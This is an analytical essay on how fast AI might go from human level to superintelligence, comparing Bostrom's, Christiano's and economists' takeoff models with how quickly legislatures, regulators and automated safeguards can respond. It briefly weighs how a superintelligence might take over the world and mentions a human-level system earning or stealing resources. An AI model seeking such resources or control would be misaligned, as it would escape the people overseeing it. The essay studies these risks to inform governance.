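# Fast AI takeoff and the limits of institutional adaptation

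## What takeoff means and how long institutions take to respond

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it, or *superintelligence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such system exists. The length of a takeoff matters because legislatures, regulators and company boards need time to respond, and a short enough takeoff would be over before they had finished.

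The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

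Writers now separate two things that Good treated as one. *Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. An *intelligence explosion* is one possible result of the loop, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The loop can run without causing an explosion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that AI systems already write code and help design experiments for their successors. They set the threshold of concern much higher, at the automation of all or nearly all of AI research and development.

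Whether the self-improvement loop explodes depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares this to *k* in reactor physics, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron gives rise to. The nuclear reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one. Yudkowsky reasons that if the equivalent number for machine intelligence is below one, efforts at self-improvement fizzle. If it is slightly above one, the outcome resembles ordinary economic growth run faster, with world output doubling every month to every year, and people keep "some chance to react". If it is far above one and the system can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its own software or acquiring more computers, it gets far ahead before anyone has built a new chip factory.

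The first reactor also shows how delay can give people time to respond. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago ran at *k* = 1.0006. Its neutron level took two minutes to double because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Fermi watched it for 28 minutes and shut it down. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. The return on each neutron would have been the same, but nobody could have moved a control rod in time. The pile shows why *generation time*, the time one turn of the self-improvement loop takes from a better system to its successor, deserves as much attention as the gain per turn. It doesn't indicate what *k* might be for AI, and Yudkowsky says plainly that he intends no argument by analogy.

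### Bostrom's bands, and other people's "slow"

Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one, and sorted the possible answers into three bands:

- **Slow takeoff:** decades or centuries.
- **Moderate takeoff:** months or years.
- **Fast takeoff:** minutes to days.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, points out that the band affects which responses are feasible, since a slow takeoff leaves time to found new institutions while a fast one leaves only the arrangements already in place. There is a gap between the fast and moderate bands, and a takeoff of three weeks would fall into it. Three weeks is a long time for a stock exchange but almost no time for an agency that writes rules.

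Other writers use the same words for different things, and "slow" is the most confusing. In February 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling, and so on.) Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes more than 23 years. Christiano's "slow" therefore describes an economy growing about six times as fast as today's, possibly followed soon by a one-year doubling. Measured in calendar time, it would probably count as a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms.

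Economic growth has almost always followed Christiano's pattern. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked the pattern against estimates of gross world product since prehistory and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. The other exception, which rests on sparser records, falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. All growth since these exceptions, including the Industrial Revolution, counts as slow. Because the label "slow" covers nearly all of recorded economic history, it is little help in judging whether a government could keep up.

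Christiano expected a gradual takeoff because people usually build a cruder version of a thing first, and a cruder version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. Weaker systems would then have severely disrupted the world before the decisive ones arrived, giving governments warning and practice, though not calm conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their long debate, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

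Tom Davidson's 2023 study for the funder Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them. This period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. The same history could therefore include a takeoff of several years by Davidson's definition, followed by one of several days by Bostrom's, and two people citing those figures would not be disagreeing.

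### Three clocks

Arguments about speed also go wrong when the two sides are timing different things. There are at least three clocks to keep apart. The laboratory clock shows when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it. The world clock shows when that capability changes life outside the company, such as what people can buy, which jobs exist or who can attack whom. The institutional clock shows how long a parliament, regulator or board takes to respond.

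Sarma and colleagues stress that AI advances in the laboratory take time to affect the world, and they separate deployment in widely used products from measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or security. They note that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. When American factories took up electricity, for example, productivity gains across the sector lagged initial adoption by two to four decades.

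Whether AI will show the same lag is unclear. Companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment. But the ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it only counts people who tried the product. It doesn't measure how quickly organizations rebuild their work around a new technology, which was the factory owners' difficulty.

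World output can also stay nearly flat and then jump. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a short essay on Christiano's definition, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and quadruples every year while the rest stays flat. After three years it has added about 6% to the economy, which a statistician could attribute to a few good years. Two years later, total output has nearly doubled. Because the AI part grew at the same rate throughout, anyone measuring it directly would have expected the jump that looked sudden in GDP.

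Some dangers arise before an AI system has any effect on the economy. A system that can break into computer networks is dangerous as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. A licensing rule that keeps it off the market delays its economic effects but does not slow progress in the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues would therefore tie safety and security measures to capability, and let labour and education policy follow the economic effects, which leave more time to watch and adjust. They also report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much lead time they believed they had.

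### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

An institution's *response time* is the time it needs to notice a change, understand it, decide what to do and act. (The military strategist John Boyd described a similar loop for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act.) Some steps can take much longer than others, and speeding up one may achieve little if another causes most of the delay.

Noticing is hard when AI progress happens privately inside companies, which is why some AI laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents. Even public information goes out of date. An international group of scientists published the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and meant it to appear yearly. According to Sarma and colleagues, it needed two updates that autumn because capabilities had moved faster than the annual cycle. Understanding means working out whether the change is real and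 what it implies. Deciding involves hearings, votes and lawyers. Acting can be as quick as switching off a server or as slow as hiring inspectors.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that the steps of an institution's response can take very different amounts of time. The first crash was off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed at once, and nine days later it issued an emergency directive that made airlines revise their flight manuals but let the aircraft keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the type three days later. The agency could decide and act within days, but it took four and a half months and a second crash to understand that the two accidents might share a cause.

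An *adaptation failure* is harm that occurs because the full response by those who could have prevented it takes longer than the time between the first visible sign and the harm. A government that had ample time and chose to do nothing has failed in a different way, because quicker procedures would not have helped.

Ordinary response times differ enormously.

| Kind of response | Example | How long it took |
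|---|---|---|
| Major statute | EU AI Act: proposal in April 2021, entry into force in August 2024, general date of application in August 2026 | 3 years 3 months to entry into force, 5 years 3 months to general application |
| Agency rule | Workplace standards of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, 1981–2010, as the US Government Accountability Office counted them in 2012 | 15 months to 19 years, with an average above 7 years |
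| Emergency order | FAA grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | 3 days after the second crash, four and a half months after the first |
| Automatic safeguard | Circuit breaker on US stock exchanges, which halts trading when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close | Almost at once, with no human decision in the moment |

The workplace agency is a notoriously slow rule-maker, so its average should not stand for all regulators. The AI Act is a fairer example. Its first prohibitions applied in February 2025, ahead of the general application date, and some duties for high-risk systems apply after that date. The European Commission proposed the law nineteen months before ChatGPT launched, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. *The closing window for AI governance*, a 2025 analysis from the think tank Centre for Future Generations,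 uses the Act as its example of a "fundamental mismatch" between regulation that takes years and technology that changes in months, and adds that the law will be difficult to amend. That description fits statutes, but they are among the slower tools governments have, and the mismatch is different for an emergency order.

How much the response time matters depends on how fast the problem grows. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months. If a law takes three years to pass, the capability will have doubled nine times by then, to 512 times its original level. If an order takes three days, the capability will have grown by less than 2%. Now suppose the capability doubles every day. It will be eight times as strong by the time the three-day order is issued, and only the automatic safeguard, of the four responses in the table, will still be on time.

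The safeguard is quick because people did the slow work of understanding and deciding in advance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the current circuit-breaker thresholds in 2012, two years after the "flash crash" of May 2010 had shown the need for them. But such a safeguard works only for the kind of event its designers had in mind. A 7% fall in an index is easy to specify, while nobody has an equally simple threshold for when an AI system has begun to improve itself too quickly.

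The remaining question is which of these responses institutions can complete in years, which in months, weeks or days, and whether anything that still needs a human decision can be done in hours.

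## Bostrom's argument about the speed of takeoff

Bostrom gave his own answer to that question in 2014, in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, where he lists what people could still do in each of his three bands. He defines takeoff as starting when a machine roughly matches one representative adult who has access to the information and technical aids of 2014. It ends when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity, a level he calls strong superintelligence.

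A slow takeoff would give governments and societies time to respond in most of the ways they normally do. Universities could train and certify new kinds of expert. Groups that were losing out could organise campaigns. Nations that feared an arms race could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them, and if one approach failed they could try another. Bostrom expects most preparations made before a slow takeoff to become obsolete, because better solutions would appear as it progressed.

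In a moderate takeoff people would have "some chance to respond", but little time to analyse the situation, test different approaches or solve complicated coordination problems. Bostrom thinks they could not build new political systems, surveillance regimes or network security protocols in time, and would have to use existing ones. A state could use its existing powers to nationalise or shut down a project if it knew about it, but a small group of insiders could keep a takeoff of this length secret. Bostrom also expects turmoil. If digital workers flooded the labour market over a few years, laid-off people might win a guaranteed income through mass protest, but it would not last long unless they could secure it through permanent power structures.

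Bostrom's moderate category covers a very wide range of takeoff durations, and his description best fits the shorter ones. A legislature could pass a law like the EU AI Act during a six-year takeoff, but not during a six-month one.

Bostrom writes that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." If the takeoff lasted days, a few simple acts might still be possible, which he compares to opening the "nuclear suitcase" from which a president can order a launch. A president can do that in minutes only because other people spent years preparing the procedure. Outsiders might also step in before a takeoff began, if they believed a project was close to one.

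Speed also affects how many projects take off at once. In his next chapter, where he also counts a takeoff lasting weeks as fast, Bostrom argues that the first project to start a fast takeoff would almost certainly finish before any other began. In that case, a government could not count on a rival laboratory to restrain the leader.

### The equation

Bostrom concedes that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution decades to centuries. He nevertheless thinks that a takeoff, if one happens, will probably be explosive, and he builds the case on a ratio:

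rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. It can rise and fall, like the difficulty of a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain for them.

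The equation is true by definition, because recalcitrance is simply effort divided by the rate of improvement. No observation could contradict it. Bostrom says it remains only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure the quantities. It is useful because it separates two questions people tend to confuse: how hard anyone is trying and how hard the problem is.

The effort has three sources: the system itself, the project that owns it, and whatever part of the outside world's work ends up improving that system. *Crossover* is the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. Past that point, every gain in capability adds substantially to the effort going into the next gain. (Bostrom notes that crossover may be a stretch of time, during which the system overtakes its engineers at one task after another.)

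Take the simplest case, in which recalcitrance is a constant *k*, all the effort comes from the system, and that effort equals its intelligence *I*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, which gives *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*)

where *A* is the starting level. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69*k*. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* reaches the same result and spells out the assumption behind it, that intelligence is nothing but a type of optimization power, so that the same units measure both. The assumption is a strong one. A system could become much better at chemistry or law without getting any better at designing AI, and only the last of these feeds back.

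Bostrom's worked example lets recalcitrance fall. Suppose people supply a constant effort *c* and the system doubles in capability every 18 months. Steady doubling under constant effort means that recalcitrance is falling in inverse proportion to intelligence, so it equals 1/*I* and d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. At crossover the system's own effort has grown to equal *c*. From then on,

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

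Each doubling now takes less time than the one before. Bostrom gives 7.5 months for the next doubling, and the times for later ones come from solving the equation.

| Capability, relative to crossover | Months after crossover | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 | 7.5 months |
| 4 times | 12.2 | 4.7 months |
| 16 times | 16.4 | 45 days |
| 64 times | 17.6 | 12 days |
| 256 times | 17.9 | 3 days |
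| 1,024 times | 17.97 | 18.5 hours |

The equation gives infinite intelligence at 18 months, so it must stop applying before then, and Bostrom expects physical limits to intervene. Without the feedback, intelligence would double every 18 months, and the same thousandfold gain would take fifteen years.

He offers the example only as an illustration, but it shows a problem with judging a takeoff by its total length. Eighteen months counts as a moderate takeoff, but most of that time passes at the beginning, when there is least to see. A year after crossover, the system is still less than four times as capable as it was, and a regulator who needs three months to act can still do so in time. In the last week, even a three-day emergency order is too slow.

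The time from crossover until the equation breaks down always equals the system's doubling time before crossover. If the system had been doubling every four months while people did most of the work, the explosion would take four months. For the explosion to take a day, the system would have to have been doubling daily before crossover. The example therefore supports a moderate takeoff. A fast takeoff would require recalcitrance to fall more steeply than it does in the example, or effort to jump.

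### Why improvement might get easier near human level

Human organisations do poorly by Bostrom's measure. People put vast effort into making them work better, but humanity's total capacity improves by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Some of that effort only prevents decline, since an organisation that suits its circumstances soon stops suiting them. Bostrom cannot see how even radical reform would produce anything faster than a slow takeoff, because people run organisations at human speed. He thinks machines may be different, for three main reasons.

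One is a missing last insight. Programmers might have everything else in place, and once somebody found the missing idea, the system could jump from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

Spare hardware could also speed up a takeoff. If software is what holds AI back, there may already be enough computers in the world to run vast numbers of copies at great speed once the software works. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang. Its effect depends on how much computing power the system already uses. A million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power for a program that runs on a PC, but a program that already fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale. Custom chips might add one or two orders of magnitude. Building new chip factories normally takes years.

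The third is ready-made content. Bostrom imagines a system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed. Within a few weeks it masters the Library of Congress. It then knows more than any human and thinks vastly faster, even though nobody has improved its algorithms.

Bostrom also gives two reasons why AI progress might appear sudden. First, a system's general reasoning component may improve quickly for years without affecting its results, until it overtakes a specialised component that had been giving better answers. Second, people may misjudge the scale of intelligence. He borrows Yudkowsky's suggestion that the village idiot and Einstein, who seem to us to mark the two ends of the scale, are almost at the same point on it. If so, an AI that had slowly passed the levels of a mouse and a chimpanzee could cross the human range in a month.

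A comment in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* objects that these last two arguments show only how observers could mistake easy progress for hard progress, not why progress would be easy. The objection is correct about the actual speed of takeoff. But institutions respond to what they can observe, so people have less time to act if capability builds up unnoticed, even when the underlying progress is no faster.

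### Grace's ten steps

The researcher Katja Grace, who wrote the reading guide, thought the case for a fairly fast takeoff was among the most controversial in the book. She broke it into ten steps, supplying some assumptions that the argument seemed to need:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
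3. The effort that goes into AI research will rise after that.
4. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance will stay similarly high for a while before crossover.
5. Either a high ratio will produce explosive growth before crossover, or crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI reaches crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, effort climbs ever faster as the system's own capability grows.
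8. Recalcitrance does not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. So a system at crossover reaches superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI probably becomes superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace did not think the argument held, and she identified step 5 as the most controversial. It also looks like the weakest. A high ratio gives fast growth, but an explosion needs growth that keeps getting faster, and step 4 is only the claim that the ratio stays high. The argument therefore depends on crossover being close, and the first four steps don't establish how far away it is.

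In Bostrom's example, the length of the takeoff depends heavily on how much the system contributes to its own improvement when it reaches human level. If it contributes one-hundredth as much as people do, his equation gives about eight and a half years to crossover and ten years for the whole takeoff. If it contributes one-tenth as much, crossover comes in under four years. If it contributes as much as people do, it starts at crossover, and the takeoff lasts only the 18 months that follow. A single machine that matched one engineer would add little to a laboratory with a thousand engineers, but a laboratory that could run ten thousand copies might pass crossover almost at once. Step 5 therefore depends largely on how much computing power is available when software reaches human level.

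Grace used Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If its search engine became 10% faster to use, and employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of their time, and its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. To get much feedback, Google would have to supply most of what its employees rely on, including ways to organise their meals and thoughts, and improve all of it together.

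### Would the reserves still be there?

Step 2 relies on spare hardware and on text the system has not yet read. The discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, where Grace posted some of her own thoughts, contains an objection to both. A machine that reads at enormous speed would presumably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Cheap computing power would likewise have gone into the weaker systems, since it helps them too. The objection adds that such reserves are one-off gains, which could speed a system up once but could not keep it accelerating.

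Later events favour the objection about content. Developers began by training large language models on much of the public web, while the models were still far below human level at most tasks. The hardware question is less settled, because a company that has just finished training a model can use the same computers to run many copies of it.

One reply in the discussion was that weaker systems might be unable to use the reserves. A library, for example, doesn't help a machine until it can really read. The person who suggested this acknowledged that the sudden ability to read would then need an explanation. Another possibility was that a human-level system could earn or steal resources that its predecessors could not. That would matter for a small team with few computers, but much less for a government project that already had all the computers it wanted.

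A better reply does not rely on the reserves. If a machine already thinks faster and remembers more than a person, and lags only in the quality of its reasoning, then it will be better than a person overall once its reasoning is as good. The first human-level system would therefore be more formidable than the term "human-level" suggests, though this does not indicate how quickly it would improve from there.

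### One project against the world

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection to step 5. He and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of takeoff on a shared blog in 2008, and the collected exchange opens with two of Hanson's posts about tools. In the first, he imagines a company called UberTool, whose products help it make better products. In the second, he describes Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who seriously proposed a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself. Engelbart's work was influential, but his group did not outgrow the rest of the computer industry. Hanson asks why a project that used AI to improve AI should do any better.

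Hanson renewed the objection when Bostrom's book appeared, and Brundage (2015) quotes him in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book. Hanson argues that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it." He says innovation comes from all over the economy, and he sees no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than everyone else combined.

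Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop was mostly open. Better software made his engineers somewhat more productive, but it didn't change their brains, which did most of the work. An AI that rewrites its own code improves the part that does the thinking. The disagreement is therefore about where improvements come from. If they come from a few general methods of reasoning, a system can find them by working on itself, but if they come from thousands of pieces of know-how spread across firms and universities, a project that stops trading with the world will fall behind it.

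Bostrom's definition of crossover slightly weakens Hanson's objection, because the system only has to match the part of the world's research capacity that goes into improving that system. If a project works in complete isolation, the outside contribution is close to zero, and crossover comes as soon as the system contributes more to its own improvement than the project's engineers do. But isolation also deprives the project of outside help, which Hanson argues is usually the source of most of a project's progress.

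More effort also may not bring faster progress. Grace compared public funding for renewable energy in OECD countries, which rose steeply around the 1979 oil crisis, with several measures of technical progress. She found surprisingly little relationship, and some of the measures were "shockingly straight." Brundage cites this as a reason to doubt Bostrom's picture of crossover. Grace studied only this case because each takes some work to investigate. She chose it before she knew the results, partly because she expected its funding to have been unstable. Funding is also a poor measure of quality-weighted effort when the number of good researchers stays the same, and AI that can do research would change that number.

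### How much resistance would stop an explosion?

Step 8 holds under weaker assumptions than it seems to require. Suppose the system supplies all the effort. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, growth still speeds up in absolute terms, although each doubling takes longer than the last. If recalcitrance rises in direct proportion to intelligence, the system gains the same amount every month. The gains shrink only if recalcitrance rises more steeply than that. A reply under *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a forum post disputing Bostrom's argument, similarly argues that high recalcitrance alone would not prevent an explosion. It would have to increase at least linearly with intelligence over the relevant range.

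In remarks that Brundage quotes, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests that AI research could one day hit "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. This might explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. If recalcitrance did grow exponentially, intelligence would grow roughly as the logarithm of time, and there would be no explosion in any band. Bengio presented the wall as a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to make more than informed guesses.

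### Years, or hours?

Bostrom concludes that a slow takeoff is possible but looks less likely than a fast or moderate one, which could take anywhere from minutes to years. Readers often remember the narrower claim that a machine might go from human level to superintelligence in hours or days, but there is much less evidence for that.

Bostrom's two most concrete illustrations are both slower than the fast band. Mastering the Library of Congress takes weeks, and the worked example takes 18 months from crossover. His case for the fast band relies on the general point that digital processes can run at electronic speed. He puts doubling times at "mere seconds in some scenarios" where gains come from better algorithms or from reserves of hardware and content. Growth that depends on building things would take longer.

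*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum essay, argues that Bostrom's case for a takeoff of hours is circular, because each of his arguments assumes that some crucial part of the process already happens in hours. For example, the hidden component that overtakes the specialised one must itself be improving at that rate. The essay's strongest objection concerns content. How long a given AI takes to absorb a library doesn't much matter, because the pace of takeoff depends on the generation time, which is the time between one version of the AI and a more capable one. Designing, training and debugging a new system has always taken much longer than a day.

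The essay also describes work that faster thinking cannot speed up. Experiments on physical systems take time to run, and a superintelligence would need factories, energy and raw materials that take time to assemble. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could take over the world in a day, but most of them concern what it could do once it was superintelligent. They don't show that becoming superintelligent would take long if the improvements were all in software. A slow takeoff and a slow takeover call for different safeguards, since an army or a regulator could still act against a slow build-up of factories after the takeoff was over.

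One commenter replied that specialised AI programs had recently gone from below human level to above it in short periods. Another quoted Christiano, who grants that a machine learning system often goes from hopeless to excellent over a few days of training. He considers this almost irrelevant to takeoff speed, because the finished system should be compared with the previous finished system. Christiano names nuclear weapons as probably the best counterexample to his rule that cruder versions come first, and explains it by special features such as the natural gap between the energy of chemical and nuclear reactions. Nobody has identified a comparable gap in intelligence, though a missing last insight of the kind Bostrom describes would be one.

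On these arguments, a takeoff of months or years depends on a feedback loop that many critics accept in some form, while a takeoff of hours also needs something unlikely, such as a large unused reserve or a sudden discovery. The faster takeoff is still possible, and preparing for it is a form of insurance, as with a reactor accident. Its low probability must be weighed against the fact that nobody could improvise a response.

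### Bostrom on timing in 2026

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This counts only the interests of existing people. Bostrom apparently replied under the paper's forum version that he would not argue that this is the correct standpoint.

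In his more elaborate models, Bostrom separates the period before AGI (artificial general intelligence) becomes technically deployable from a deliberate pause between that moment and its release. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause, because researchers could study the real system, test it while slowly raising its capabilities, and use its help. Perhaps another year of good progress would follow, then several slower years. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

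This plan assumes that a company or government has the system under control and can choose to wait. In a moderate takeoff, developers could spend months testing if they can hold capability steady while they work. A takeoff of hours would leave no time for this. Bostrom also says in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch, but a more continuous and distributed process of advances and deployments. He keeps the single launch as a simplification and expects its lessons to carry over. The difference matters considerably for institutions, because a gradual rollout gives them many chances to intervene but no obvious day on which to stop.

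Bostrom gives a long list of ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide that it had been pointless and refuse another when it would have helped. A pause could also create the kind of reserve he described in 2014. If governments halted the development of AI systems while chips and algorithms went on improving, developers could use several years of accumulated progress at once when the halt ended, and people would have had no practice living with intermediate systems. The objection that reserves get used up as they appear assumes that developers are free to use them, which a pause would prevent. Extending the halt to chips and algorithms would keep the reserve small, but it would take more enforcement, and he warns that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction.

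## Mathematical models of how fast AI could improve itself

Bostrom's equation relates two quantities that nobody has measured, so it can't show how long a takeoff would last. Economists have since modeled the same loop with quantities they can try to estimate from the history of research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a short version of such a model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors also include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and people at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because labs can use a better algorithm almost at once, but usually have to wait years for factories to produce a better chip.

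### From better software to faster research

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for the effective amount of research labour that goes into improving it. The model is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *E*^λ / *A*^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as the software improves, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. At β = 1, it halves every time the software doubles in quality.

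Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. Better software has two opposing effects here: it adds researchers, which speeds progress up, and it uses up ideas, which slows progress down. The ratio *r* = λ/β, the *returns to research effort*, shows which effect is stronger. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, software quality keeps growing by the same percentage each year. Below 1, progress fades even though machines are doing all the work.

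The assumption that *E* rises in step with *A* is easiest to defend when better software makes AI cheaper to run. When it makes AI more capable instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that research labour rises in proportion to capability, which they acknowledge may be questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how odd the results can be. Under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

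### The evidence on *r*

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI and estimated research labour from the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values at which no explosion would occur. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

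The interval for language models, the systems that the leading companies build, lies entirely above 1. But developers used far more computing power every year over the period the data cover, and some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind current language models), help mainly at large scale. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to hardware, in which case *r* would be lower once the stock of computers stopped growing.

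Other errors could bias the estimates in either direction. Counting the authors in one subfield leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the subfield borrows. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true *r* could be higher. Existing estimates for AI measure how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the models run. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize", and call for experiments.

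### A worked example

The central estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across the three subfields, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements alone have been taking to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

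They stop there. The table carries the same arithmetic further.

| Doublings completed | Software quality, relative to the start | Months elapsed | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 8 | 10.6 | 2 months |
| 6 | 64 | 15.3 | 27 days |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 12 days |
| 11 | 2,048 | 18.0 | 1 week |
| 19 | about 520,000 | 18.9 | 19 hours |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 19.0 | 1 hour |

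The doublings take no more than 19 months in total, however many there are, so the curve has a vertical asymptote, much like Bostrom's. The doubling time falls to a week only in the last month before the asymptote, and to under a day only in the last few days.

The model is unlikely to hold that far. The doubling time reaches an hour only after a billionfold improvement on the same computers, and Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 at some point as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how distant those are. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) likewise predicts that the laws of physics will prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, and the growth rates in the lower half of the table are far higher.

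The first 17 months are uncertain too. Tadepalli's version of the model caps λ at 1, because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. A value of 1.40 would mean that each researcher becomes more productive as their number grows. Tadepalli points out that data from a period of steady growth can be used to estimate only *r*, the ratio of λ to β. If *r* stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, then β is 0.72, and reaching a tenfold pace takes 12 doublings and about 23 months. Two laboratories with the same *r* could therefore accelerate at different speeds.

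The example also covers only software. In the simulations for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, overall progress would at first drop to half its recent pace. A tenfold increase in the pace of software progress would then make AI as a whole improve five times as fast as now, and the five weeks would become ten.

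The example is too slow because it starts at today's pace, leaving out any immediate speedup from completing automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. They divide OpenAI's daily output, about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words), by the roughly 500,000 tokens that a model generates on a research task lasting up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction.

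If labour rose a thousandfold at once and λ were 1.40, progress under this equation would be about 16,000 times as fast, with a doubling every 12 minutes. If λ were 0.5, it would be 32 times as fast, with a doubling every four days or slightly longer. The first figure is absurd, which suggests that an equation with labour as its only input breaks down when labour grows that much. Experiments, training runs and tasks that only people can do would then limit the speed of progress.

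### Why the length of a generation matters
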